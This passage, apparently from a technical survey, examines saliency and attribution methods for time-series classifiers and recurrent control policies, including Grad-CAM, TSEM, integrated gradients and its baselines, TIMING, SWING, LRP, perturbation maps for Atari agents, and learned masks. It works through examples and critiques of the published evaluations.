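Even a map with a proper time axis is less precise than it looks. The score at position $t$ describes an activation that depends on a stretch of the input called its receptive field. Wang and colleagues' filters are 8, 5 and 3 steps wide, so each activation in the last layer depends on 14 input steps. Although the map has a value for every step, a narrow peak can come from anything within those 14.

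The position of the peak also depends on how the network aligns activations with time steps. Some networks align each activation with the middle of its receptive field, while others align it with the newest step, so that no activation uses later inputs. The same computation can therefore appear about seven steps more recent in one map than in another. This shift hardly matters for finding a plateau in a long recording, but it does matter for determining how far back in time inputs still affect a policy.

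Many networks shorten the time axis from layer to layer, so their last layer has fewer positions than the input. Researchers usually interpolate the class activation map to the input's length. This produces a smooth curve with a value at every time step, but the interpolated values contain no new information.

*Exploring how deep learning decodes anomalous diffusion via Grad-CAM* (Bae, Baek and Jeong, 2024) examines how much blurring this causes in a classifier. The network reads the path of a particle moving in two dimensions and identifies which of eight kinds of random motion produced it, with about 90 per cent accuracy. The input has 1,000 time steps, and the layers repeatedly halve the time axis until 32 positions are left. The filter sizes imply that each position could in principle respond to any part of the path, not just the roughly 31 steps it would cover if the path were divided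 evenly.

To find out which time steps each position responds to, Bae and colleagues gave the network an input of all zeros, changed the value at a single time step to 1, and recorded the change in the last layer. Each position responded mainly to a limited stretch, so they assigned each Grad-CAM score to 225 steps. The first score covers steps 1 to 225, the second covers steps 26 to 250, and so on. A step in the middle of the path falls within nine of these overlapping stretches. For a robot that acts 100 times a second, one score would cover more than two seconds. The 225-step width comes from a test on an input of zeros, and real paths may produce wider or narrower responses.

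The maps are less informative for short paths. Where the study used paths of varying length, some had only 10 steps, and Bae and colleagues padded the input with zeros before the path. A 10-step path then fills less than a third of the input steps covered by one map position, so the map cannot distinguish the path's beginning from its end. The same problem affects a policy with a long fixed window at the start of an episode, if its designers fill the missing history with zeros.

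Coarse scores can still be informative. To test their maps, Bae and colleagues divided each path into equal, non-overlapping stretches, one for each position in the last layer. They then erased the stretches in a chosen band of scores by holding the particle at the origin. Erasing higher-scoring stretches reduced accuracy more, and erasing stretches from any band in the top 70 per cent reduced it more than erasing random ones. Their version of Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class probability and has no ReLU, so scores can be negative.

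Holding a particle in place creates a pause with a jump at each end, and one of the eight kinds of motion consists of such pauses and jumps. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the edit rather than the missing information. Random erasure has the same flaw, so the comparison with it is more reliable than the size of any single drop in accuracy.

A map computed from an earlier layer shows timing more precisely, but that layer may not yet contain the pattern behind the decision. In Bae and colleagues' network, the first block of layers already separated out motion in which each step tends to reverse the previous one. The network needed three blocks to fully separate motions that differ in how their speed drifts over the whole path.

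For the table-tennis policy, the activation map would have to come from an earlier layer, since the last one probably has no time axis. The second layer would have five positions, which cover lags 0 to 3, 1 to 4, 2 to 5, 3 to 6 and 4 to 7. If each position adds its score to all four of its lags, lags 3 and 4 receive four contributions each, while lags 0 and 7 receive one. Five equal scores would then produce a peak in the middle of the window that has nothing to do with the policy. Dividing each lag's total by its number of contributions removes the peak, but the map remains blurred because each score is still spread over four lags.

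### Getting the features back

CAM can't score the table-tennis policy's 11 channels separately because the first convolution combines them into weighted sums, and every later layer works with those sums. The newer methods Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM have the same limitation because they combine the same activations. Grad-CAM++ changes how the gradients form the weights on those activations, and Score-CAM takes the weights from the network's output instead.

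Pham, Kuestenmacher and Ploeger (2022) changed the network itself in *TSEM*, a multivariate time-series classifier based on an earlier design called XCM. In one branch of XCM, two-dimensional convolutions produce a table with a row for each variable and a column for each time step. A second branch convolves along time only and produces another row, which XCM adds to the table. Pham and colleagues object that the resulting map has one more row than the input, and that the convolution that then combines the rows covers only nearby time steps, although the relevant steps may be far apart.

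TSEM keeps the first branch and replaces the second with an LSTM that reads the whole series. The network stretches the LSTM's output, a list of numbers, to the length of the series and uses it to weight the columns of the table. The weighted table still has the shape of the input, so CAM or Grad-CAM can score each variable at each step. For the table-tennis window, this would give all 88 scores.

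The multiplication creates a problem for the explanation because the weight on each column depends on everything the LSTM has processed. Suppose an event at step 3 causes the LSTM to put a large weight on step 40. The event was essential to the decision, but the map is computed from the weighted table, so it assigns a high score to step 40. Step 3 gets a high score only if its own entries in the table are large. TSEM recovers the feature axis for the convolutional branch but does not show the influence that passes through the LSTM.

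Pham and colleagues compared TSEM's accuracy with that of other explainable classifiers on 30 datasets. Its average rank was 3.5, against 3.7 for XCM and 3.2 for STAM, a recurrent network with attention, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. On two datasets with more than 1,000 time steps, TSEM beat XCM by 72 per cent to 58 and by 76 to 52. This fits the argument for an LSTM, although STAM reached 75 per cent on the first. The comparison has some odd entries, such as an accuracy of 1 per cent for every model on a dataset of spoken Arabic digits, where guessing among ten digits should give about 10. Something presumably went wrong in training or in handling that dataset.

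The evidence on TSEM's maps comes from a single dataset of hand gestures, recorded as three channels of acceleration. Pham and colleagues found the maps about as faithful as XCM's, and slightly better on two of the four measures. They also randomised the input and checked whether the map changed, as it should if it depends on the input. Of the ten methods they tried with TSEM, only plain CAM and two variants of Grad-CAM++ passed this check.

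Their test of the feature axis is much weaker. It requires that a variable's scores, summed over time, not equal exactly one divided by the number of variables, with a similar condition for each time step. Almost any map that isn't perfectly uniform will pass. A more useful test would hide the highest-scoring variable and compare the effect with that of hiding another variable at the same time steps.

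TSEM also can't explain a policy already trained with a different architecture. It would have to replace that policy's network, and the new policy might behave differently. All of its published tests are on classifiers.

In portfolio management, a score per time step leaves out much of what a user wants to know. An agent repeatedly divides money among assets, and its owner may want to know which asset's prices or which market indicator led to a trade. Shi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *XPM*, proposed an explainable reinforcement learning framework for this task. Guan and Liu (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, use integrated gradients to score the individual features of another portfolio agent. This method scores the inputs directly, so it doesn't depend on a convolutional layer keeping them separate.

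### Why recurrent networks need something else

A recurrent policy has a state at every time step, but its output layer reads only the latest one, so the sequence of states can't be treated as a layer of convolutional activations. Applying the output layer's weights to an earlier state gives the output the policy would have produced at that step, not that step's contribution to the present decision.

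A memory that holds a single number illustrates the difference. At each update, the state keeps 80 per cent of its value and adds the new input, so $h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. The output is the state itself. The input is 1 at the first step and 0 at the next three.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State, read as a map | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
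| Change in state | 1 | −0.2 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Contribution to the output at step 4 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the states as a map gives substantial scores to three steps at which nothing happened. The changes in the state from one step to the next add up to the final output, but using them as the map gives those same steps negative scores, because it wrongly attributes the fading of the old memory to the new inputs. Only the bottom row attributes the output to the input that produced it.

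Grad-CAM works on convolutional layers that come before a recurrent one, for instance in a policy that processes each camera image with convolutions and passes the result to an LSTM. For the current image, it produces a spatial map like the one for the racing agent. For an older image, if the gradient fades as it passes back through the LSTM, the filter weights shrink, and so do all the values in the map.

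## Gradients traced back through time

Gradients fade as they pass back through an LSTM, which weakens Grad-CAM on older images and affects every other map that relies on those gradients. The simplest of these is the plain gradient map, which works on any differentiable network, keeps the features separate and takes one backward pass.

### One block for each pair of time steps

Let $x_t$ be the observation at step $t$ and $y_s$ the policy's outputs at step $s$. The Jacobian block

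$$J_{s,t} = \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}$$

is a table of derivatives with a row for each output and a column for each input feature. For the table-tennis policy, each block has 8 rows and 11 columns. One entry might be the rate at which the first joint's command changes with the ball height received $s-t$ steps earlier. Blocks with $t$ later than $s$ are zero because the policy can't read future observations, and so are blocks with lags above 7, which lie outside the window. The gradient map for one joint takes that joint's row from each of the eight remaining blocks, which gives the 88 scores.

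These scores are rates per unit of input. If engineers supplied the ball's position in millimetres instead of metres and rescaled the first layer to match, the policy would behave identically but its scores for the ball would shrink a thousandfold. To compare the scores for a joint angle and a ball position, we have to multiply each derivative by how much that input typically varies. Normalising the inputs has the same effect.

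For a recurrent network, we can picture one copy of the network per time step, each passing its state to the next. The chain rule then gives the block as a product:

$$\frac{\partial y_T}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial y_T}{\partial h_T}\;\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Only the number of middle factors increases with the lag. In the linear case, with state $h_t = a h_{t-1} + b x_t$ and output $c h_T$, each middle factor is $a$, so the score at lag $k$ is $c\,b\,a^k$. With $b = c = 1$, the score at lag 10 is about 0.001 for $a = 0.5$ and 0.35 for $a = 0.9$. If $a$ is negative, the scores alternate in sign from one lag to the next, even though the network applies the same rule to every observation.

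### Forgetting and saturation

In the linear network, a score of 0.001 is accurate for a change of any size. Raising the old input by 1 raises the output by 0.001, and raising it by 100 raises the output by 0.1, so the network retains almost none of that input.

A saturated gate can produce the same score for an input that the network depends on completely. Suppose a start signal $x = 1$ arrives ten steps before the decision. It opens a gate $\sigma(20x - 10)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that LSTM gates use, and the open gate writes a 1 into a memory that does not decay.

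| Memory | Gradient at lag 10 | Output with signal | Output without signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves at each step | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Filled through a saturated gate | 0.0009 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The gradients are almost equal, but removing the signal has about a thousand times more effect on the second network. The gate is fully open at 1 and would still be fully open at 0.9.

An LSTM can have both problems. Its cell state follows $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde c_t$, where the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old state remains and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate value $\tilde c_t$ enters. The output is $h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$, where $o_t$ is the output gate. Along the direct path through the cell states, the derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one is the product of the forget gates between them, so it fades slowly if the gates stay close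 to 1.

*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* derives a faster decay by approximating each step's factor as $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)f_t$ and multiplying the factors together. This overstates the fading, because on the direct route the output gate and the $\tanh$ apply only once, when the network reads out the final state. With $f = 0.99$, $o = 0.5$ and $1-\tanh^2 c = 0.8$, the approximation leaves 0.0001 after ten steps, while the direct route leaves 0.36. Whether gradients in an LSTM vanish therefore depends on the gates that the network has learned.

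### Blank maps from accurate LSTMs

The same study tested how far trained LSTM classifiers suffer from fading. Each artificial series consisted of random noise in 100 features over 100 time steps. The researchers added 1 to every value in a box covering some features and a stretch of time for one class, and subtracted 1 for the other, so only the box distinguished the classes. They scored each gradient map's match to the box with a weighted Jaccard similarity, which takes the smaller and larger of the two values at each entry and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones, so a perfect match scores 1.

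| Position of the box | LSTM accuracy | LSTM map score | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Map score with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

With the early box, the LSTM classifies little better than chance, so a map that leaves the box blank is probably accurate. With the middle box, the LSTM is almost always correct and must be using the box, yet the map score is zero to three decimals. The study treats both results as vanishing saliency, but only the middle-box result shows the map missing something the network uses.

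Saturation is one possible reason. Another is that the box covers many entries, each with a tiny effect, and these effects can add up to a decisive one. The measure also gives small gradients a low score even when they are in the right place. As published, its formula compares the map with the absolute values of the input, including noise, so even a map that marked exactly the box would score below 1. A map with the right shape but values near 0.001 would score close to 0.

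The proposed remedy, input-cell attention, feeds the LSTM a weighted mixture of all observations so far instead of the current one. At step $t$, an attention layer computes weights $A_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^{\top}))$ from the stacked observations $X_t$, and the cell receives $M_t = A_tX_t$. The gradient can then pass from the final step through $M_T$ to any earlier observation without passing through the updates in between. Better saliency maps did not always come with better accuracy. When the box's position varied from series to series, the network with input-cell attention reached 77.6 per cent accuracy, while an LSTM with ordinary attention over its hidden states reached 100 per cent with a lower map score.

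The study's brain-scan experiment is more informative about plain LSTMs. Classifiers had to identify the task a person was doing from a scan covering the task and a rest period after it. Classifiers trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it held no useful information. Yet more than 70 per cent of the tenth of inputs that the LSTM's gradients ranked highest came from the rest period. The attention network's map was a better guide to the inputs the LSTM needed. Removing the inputs that this map ranked highest reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the tenth chosen by the LSTM's own gradients.

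### Memory cells in a maze-playing robot

Those experiments all used classifiers. Lee, van Baar and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers*, examined a reinforcement-learning policy at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL). The policy receives overhead camera images of a circular maze and tilts the maze to move a ball from the outer ring to the centre. Its five actions are tilting either way around each of two axes and doing nothing. Convolutional layers process each image, an LSTM carries information forward in time, and a linear layer computes a score for each action.

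Lee and colleagues scored the LSTM's memory cells instead of past images. The score for action $a$ is the sum of $W_{aj}h_j$ over all cells $j$, where $W_{aj}$ is the weight from the cell to the action and $h_j$ is the cell's activation. They use the product because a cell contributes little to the action if either its weight or its activation is near zero. They then set negative products to zero, which hides any cell that counted against the chosen action, as the ReLU does in Grad-CAM. Finally, they express each remaining product as a share of the total.

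In a run on the real robot, fewer than 10 per cent of the cells accounted for half of the total at each step. Some cells contributed to only one action, and others contributed only when the ball was in one ring or one small region of the maze.

Lee and colleagues measured how long a cell's output gate had been open before the cell became a leading contributor. Across 40 simulated runs, some of these delays exceeded 20 steps when the ball was about 9 pixels from the centre, but they were 10 steps or fewer when it was farther out. They suggest that the ball picks up speed faster near the centre, so the policy needs more time to slow it before a turn.

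Lee and colleagues also ran the policy without its memory by withholding the previous LSTM states. The policy could still move the ball inwards, but took longer to get it through the last opening than through the outer ones. This result agrees with the delays and is better evidence, because it shows how the policy behaves when its memory is removed. A gate may open 20 steps early for reasons unrelated to the later action, and the delay doesn't identify which image mattered. Lee and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and give no times or success rates for the test without memory.

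### Adding gradients along a path

Multiplying weight by activation works in the maze policy because the last layer is linear, so the products add up to the action's score, apart from any constant bias. In a nonlinear network, the products of gradient and input generally don't add up to the output. Suppose the output is a gate of 2 multiplied by a value of 3. (A real LSTM gate can't exceed 1, but 2 keeps the arithmetic simple.) The gradient is 3 for the gate and 2 for the value, so each input gets a score of 6, and the scores total 12 when the output is only 6.

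Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

For a temporal policy, $i$ runs over every feature at every time step. The second equation is the completeness property, which means that the scores sum to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline.

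In the example, the line from zero passes through a gate of $2\alpha$ and a value of $3\alpha$. The gradient with respect to the gate is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5. Multiplying that average by the gate's change of 2 gives a score of 3. The gradient with respect to the value is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and multiplying by the value's change of 3 also gives 3. The two scores now sum to 6.

The line from the baseline to the input, along which integrated gradients averages the gradient, also crosses the region where a saturated gate responds. For the start signal, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives a score of 1.000, where the plain gradient was 0.0009. In the memory that halves at each step, the score stays at 0.001. Comparing the plain gradient map with the integrated gradients map can therefore help distinguish saturation from forgetting, provided the input differs from its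 baseline.

A program approximates the integral by summing gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output and adding points if they don't. This check catches numerical errors but doesn't show whether the baseline is suitable.

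The straight line is also a choice. If the gate moves to 2 first, with the value still at zero, the gate gets 0 and the value gets 6. Changing them in the opposite order reverses the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions. For a policy, it isn't obvious that all time steps should change together, since the observations arrived one after another.

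### When zero is a reading

Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to represent a complete absence of signal and to give an output near zero. A black image does this for many image classifiers. But for a robot, zero is often an ordinary reading, as it was for the ball at the centre of the table. A zero from a foot sensor, for example, means the foot is off the ground.

Suppose a walking policy swings its leg forward because the foot sensor reads zero. With a baseline of zero, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so the sensor gets a score of zero, however strongly the policy depends on it. With a baseline of 1, which means the foot is on the ground, the sensor can get a nonzero score. A baseline of 1 makes sense here because the question is why the leg is swinging instead of bearing weight.

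Requiring a neutral output doesn't settle the choice of baseline, as the gate and value of 2 and 3 show:

| Baseline gate | Baseline value | Output at baseline | Gate's score | Value's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Three of these baselines give an output of zero, but their maps all differ. Setting an LSTM's inputs to zero doesn't close its gates. A gate with no bias is half open, at 0.5, when its inputs are zero.

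A user can draw many baselines from recorded data and average the resulting maps, rather than rely on a single baseline. The averaged scores then sum to the output minus the average output over those baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows. To explain a classifier of pressure recordings, *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) uses a baseline that leaves out one chosen property of the signal, so the map concerns that property.

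The baseline can also be another real input. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses one run of a forecasting system as the baseline for the next. In table tennis, the window from a returned ball could be the baseline for the window from a similar ball that the policy missed. The scores would sum to the difference between the two commands, and inputs identical in both windows would score zero.

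### Integrated gradients made for time series

Scaling a whole window towards zero preserves its shape. Halfway along the line, the table-tennis ball is half as far from the centre of the table and moving at half its speed. Such a ball may never have occurred with the arm in a similarly scaled position, so the gradients there may have little to do with the policy's normal behaviour.

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) addresses this with temporality-aware integrated gradients. At each point on the path, the method scales random stretches of time in random features towards zero and leaves the rest at their actual values. An input's score averages its gradients from the points where it was scaled. The gradients therefore also show how the network responds when part of a temporal pattern is missing, and the partly scaled inputs stay closer to real data.

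Jang and colleagues mostly tested classifiers with a single GRU layer. They removed the top-ranked inputs one at a time and added up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. When the task was to predict death using intensive-care records, removing 50 inputs gave a total of 0.366 with TIMING and 0.342 with ordinary integrated gradients, each with a standard error of 0.021. When they removed a tenth of the inputs, TIMING's gains on six real datasets ranged from 1.0 to 109.8 per cent, and four of the six were below 12 per cent.

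Those figures come from tests that replaced removed values with zero, which is also the method's reference value. When average values were used, the gain on the intensive-care data fell from 8.7 per cent to about 3 per cent. On an artificial dataset where the informative inputs were known, TIMING found about as many of them as ordinary integrated gradients did, and two methods that learn masks found many more. TIMING also loses completeness, so users can no longer check the sum of the scores or read a score as a share of the output.

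*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) explains the change in a prediction between two times. For a controller, this would mean explaining why a command jumped from one step to the next. The paper's method, SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), uses the window that ended one step earlier as its baseline. To compare times farther apart, it follows a path through the actual windows between them and interpolates only between neighbours. It averages the results over the baselines for the two times. The scores sum exactly to the change in the prediction, so completeness is preserved.

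On intensive-care records with an LSTM classifier, removing the 50 top-ranked inputs changed the output by a total of 0.0239 with SWING, 0.0134 with ordinary integrated gradients and 0.0150 with TIMING, where a larger change is better. Removing the 50 lowest-ranked inputs changed it by 0.0178, 0.0336 and 0.0312 respectively, where a smaller change is better. The test replaces each removed value with the one before it, which Kim and colleagues reasonably chose because the replacements look more like real data than zeros do. But SWING's baseline also replaces each value with the previous one, so the test favours SWING, just as replacing values with zeros favours TIMING.

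SWING's advantage also depends on the interval between the two predictions. At 24 steps, a variant without the historical baseline and path did better on the top-ranked inputs (0.0458 against 0.0411), but the full method was still much better on the lowest-ranked ones.

SWING assigns a score of zero to any reading that stays constant throughout the window. This is correct for explaining a change, but a constant reading may be the reason a robot is holding its arm still. An older variant, Temporal Integrated Gradients in the *Time Interpret* (2023) library, cuts the series off at a chosen time and interpolates only the last remaining step.

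*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) applies an invertible transformation to the input, such as a Fourier transform into frequencies, and integrates the gradients in the new coordinates, so that these receive the scores instead of the time points. The scores still sum to the change in output. In the paper's example, a small classifier separates slow oscillations from fast ones. A map over time highlights points at regular intervals, while the map over frequencies assigns the entire score to one frequency.

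This could also simplify the earlier velocity example, where the newest and oldest ball positions received large scores that depended on the baseline. If we replace the oldest position with the ball's displacement since then, the displacement gets a score of −5 metres per second and the newest position gets zero. Both earlier baselines give this result because the ball doesn't move in either. However, we have to know beforehand that displacement is a useful coordinate.

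### SmoothGrad and relevance propagation

Gradient maps often look speckled because the gradient can change sharply between nearby inputs. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a map for each and averages the maps. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual noise level as 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range. *SmoothGrad* attributes the speckle to noisy gradients but allows that its sharper maps might have other causes.

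Averaging gradients over noisy inputs only partly corrects the underestimate caused by a saturated gate. For the start signal, noise of 0.1 raises the average gradient from 0.0009 to about 0.007, and noise of 0.2 raises it to about 0.14, although removing the signal changes the output by 1. Independent noise at each time step can also destroy motion information. If the ball's position ranges over a table 2.74 metres long, 10 per cent noise on the oldest and newest positions gives the velocity a typical error of 5.5 metres per second, which is more than the ball's speed of 5 metres per second in the example.

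Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. It doesn't multiply derivatives, so a saturated unit doesn't automatically block the score. LSTMs need a special rule for multiplying a gate by a value. A common rule gives all the relevance to the value and none to the gate. If a gate of 2 multiplies a value of 3, the value gets 6 and the gate gets 0, whereas integrated gradients gives each of them 3. The rule can therefore give no relevance to an observation that influenced the decision only by opening a gate, such as a start signal.

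LRP can also give different maps for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks with identical outputs, one subtracting 1 before a ReLU and the other after it, and LRP assigns their inputs different scores. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same map, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods with this property. A difference between two policies' LRP maps therefore doesn't show that the policies respond differently to any observation.

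## Removing parts of the history, and separating time steps from features

Another way to score part of the input is to change it, run the network again, and measure how the output responds. Because the score depends only on that response, two networks that compute the same function get the same map, which relevance propagation does not guarantee. This method needs no gradients or access to the policy's weights, but it takes many runs, and the user has to choose what replaces the removed part.

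### Half the squared change in the output

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a perturbation score for policies that play video games. To score a location on the latest screen, they blur the image around it, run the policy on the altered screen and compute

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(x) - z(x')\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the original history, $x'$ is the altered one, and $z$ is the list of action scores before softmax. The squared length is the sum of the squared score changes over all actions. The same formula works for a value estimate, which is a single number. For the table-tennis policy, the sum could cover all eight joint commands or just one.

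Squaring removes the sign, so the score doesn't show whether the altered region favoured an action or counted against it. It also means that doubling the change in the output quadruples the score. For small changes to the input, the score is proportional to the squared slope of the output in the direction of the blur. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that using this direction makes their maps easier to interpret than plain gradient maps. A gradient can point towards changes that make no visual sense, whereas a blur always gives the policy less information about what is at that spot.

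They chose action scores over probabilities because the maps were sharper. The toy policy with inputs A, B and C shows a drawback of this choice.

| Input removed | Change in left, stay, right | From action scores | After subtracting the average change | From probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1.5, 0, 0 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| C | 0, 0, +3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.27 |

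With raw action scores, A ranks above B, even though removing A doesn't change any of the probabilities. Subtracting the average change across actions before squaring corrects this without applying softmax to the scores.

Greydanus and colleagues score every fifth pixel along each axis of the 80-by-80-pixel Atari screens, so each map takes 256 runs. For the table-tennis policy, altering each input separately would take 88 runs. Each run returns all eight commands, so these runs would produce the maps for every joint.

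### The latest frame, or an earlier one with a replay

These Atari policies have an LSTM, so their decisions depend on every screen since the game began. The saliency score could be computed for any of those screens, but Greydanus and colleagues alter only the latest one and leave the LSTM's memory unchanged. This takes little compute because the network runs for only one step per altered screen.

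Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, did the same with an agent that has attention built in. They ran it for more than 200 unaltered frames, then fed it the final frame repeatedly, starting from the same memory each time but with the blur in a different place. The map shows how the policy uses the final frame given that memory, but can't show what the earlier frames contributed.

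In this agent, the memory also directs the attention. At each step, the agent uses its memory state from the previous step to form queries, which are lists of numbers that specify what to look for or where to look. The final frame therefore has no influence on the queries used to read it. Mott and colleagues found that the agent often watches a spot some distance from the player and acts when a ball or bullet crosses it. Blurring that spot in the final frame can show that the policy responds to it, but not which earlier event led the agent to watch it.

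A low score for an object on the latest screen is ambiguous for the same reason. Greydanus and colleagues found moments in Pong when blurring the ball had little effect on the policy, but blurring would also have little effect on a policy that remembered the ball's path.

To score an earlier frame, we can load the memory state saved just before it, feed in the altered frame, and replay the recorded frames that followed. We then compare the final output with the original one. In the section on activation maps, the single-number memory kept 80 per cent of its value at each step and received an input of 1 followed by three zeros. Setting its latest input to zero changes nothing, because that input is already zero. Setting the first input to zero and replaying the rest lowers the final output from 0.51 to 0, which gives a score of 0.13.

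Each region altered in a frame at lag $\ell$ requires $\ell + 1$ updates. Scoring 256 regions in each of the last 20 frames would require 53,760 updates, compared with 256 for the latest frame alone. Using larger regions or scoring only a sample of the frames would reduce the number of updates.

Replaying the recorded frames after an altered frame measures only the altered frame's influence through the agent's memory. Mott and colleagues' agent also receives its previous action and reward as inputs, so isolating memory requires replaying the recorded actions and rewards too. Letting the simulator continue from the altered frame would measure the total effect, through both memory and the environment.

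Greydanus and colleagues tried a much simpler test of memory. They shrank the LSTM's cell state by 1 per cent and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, memory seemed to matter most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also changes the whole cell state at once, so it doesn't identify which frames mattered. Because the change is so small, the test can also miss the importance of a saturated cell, as a gradient can.

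Any method that only removes things shares SARFA's difficulty with absences. Adding an object is one way around this. Mott and colleagues drew an extra fish into the screens of the submarine game Seaquest, coming from a side where fish never appeared at that point in training. The agent moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the picture, so the shot didn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

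### What to put in the gap

Attribution methods usually replace the removed values with zeros, an average, a blurred copy, or values from other recordings. In standardised data, such as the series that Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) used in *Time to Focus*, the dataset average is zero, but the average over one short window can be very different.

In the earlier table-tennis example, the ball travels along the table at −5 metres per second, so its position falls by 0.05 metres every 10 milliseconds, from 0.85 to 0.50 metres. To see how the choice affects this history, suppose we replace only the reading at lag 3, which is 0.65.

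| Fill at lag 3 | New reading | Apparent speed into this step | Apparent speed out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 m | −5 m/s | −5 m/s |
| Zero, the centre of the table | 0 m | −70 m/s | +60 m/s |
| Average of the window | 0.675 m | −2.5 m/s | −7.5 m/s |
| Blur over three time steps | 0.65 m | −5 m/s | −5 m/s |
| Reading from another rally | 1.10 m | +40 m/s | −50 m/s |

With the zero fill, the ball appears to jump to the centre of the table and back within 20 milliseconds. If one of the network's filters detects paddle hits from reversals in the ball's direction, it will respond, the command will change, and the map will give lag 3 a high score. The network really does respond this way, but to a kind of history that was absent from its training, so its response may not be sensible. The high score is weak evidence of how the reading of 0.65 affected the original command.

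Blurring a reading over time, by contrast, leaves steady motion unchanged, so the score is zero however the network uses that reading. Blurring a screen works better because it smears small objects such as a ball. Greydanus and colleagues prefer blurring to covering part of the screen with a grey square because the square adds edges and a colour that weren't in the picture, and the network may respond to those.

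A reading from another rally is realistic by itself but creates a jump because it doesn't fit the readings around it. Sampling only readings that fit would give values very close to 0.65 and remove almost nothing. We can avoid the jump by replacing the ball's whole path with one from another rally, preferably one in which the arm was in a similar position. This gives a single score for the path instead of one for each lag, but a realistic alteration probably can't support more detail when the ball moves so smoothly.

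Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, measured how realistic several fills were on artificial series. They estimated the probability distribution of the original series and computed the log-likelihood of the altered ones, where values nearer zero mean a better match. In one experiment, filling with the mean was less realistic (−30.8) than filling with zeros (−25.2). Extrmask, an earlier method that learns its fill, scored −22.5, but it derives the fill from the series it is explaining, so the fill may still contain the information that the method is supposed to remove.

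The values that replace the removed data also affect the size of the result. On a classifier that predicts death in intensive care, Liu and colleagues removed the same top-ranked fifth of each record using two different replacements. Replacing the values with zeros lowered the probability of the predicted outcome by 0.17, while replacing them with each measurement's average over time lowered it by 0.02. A removal score is therefore hard to interpret unless the replacement values are stated with it.

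### Masks that consider the inputs together

Removing inputs one at a time can miss inputs that duplicate each other. Suppose a driving policy brakes if a warning light is visible in either of two frames, and the light is visible in both. Removing the light from either frame alone doesn't change the policy's action, so both frames get a score of zero.

A learned mask considers all the inputs at once. It has a number $m$ between 0 and 1 for each feature at each time step, and it mixes the original input $x$ with a fill $r$:

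$$x' = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot r$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry of one table is multiplied by the matching entry of the other. An optimiser adjusts the mask to hide as much as possible while keeping the network's output close to the original, and the entries that stay near 1 are the explanation. In the warning light example, the mask has to keep one of the two frames, but which one is arbitrary. A zero in a learned mask therefore means that the network can produce nearly the same output without that input, though it may still use the input when it is present.

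ContraLSP, by Liu and colleagues, learns both the mask and the fill, which a recurrent network produces for each series. Training sorts the fills into two clusters and pushes each fill towards members of the other cluster, so that a masked stretch resembles a different kind of series rather than a faint copy of the current one. A penalty also limits the size of the fill.

The mask entries come from noisy gates,

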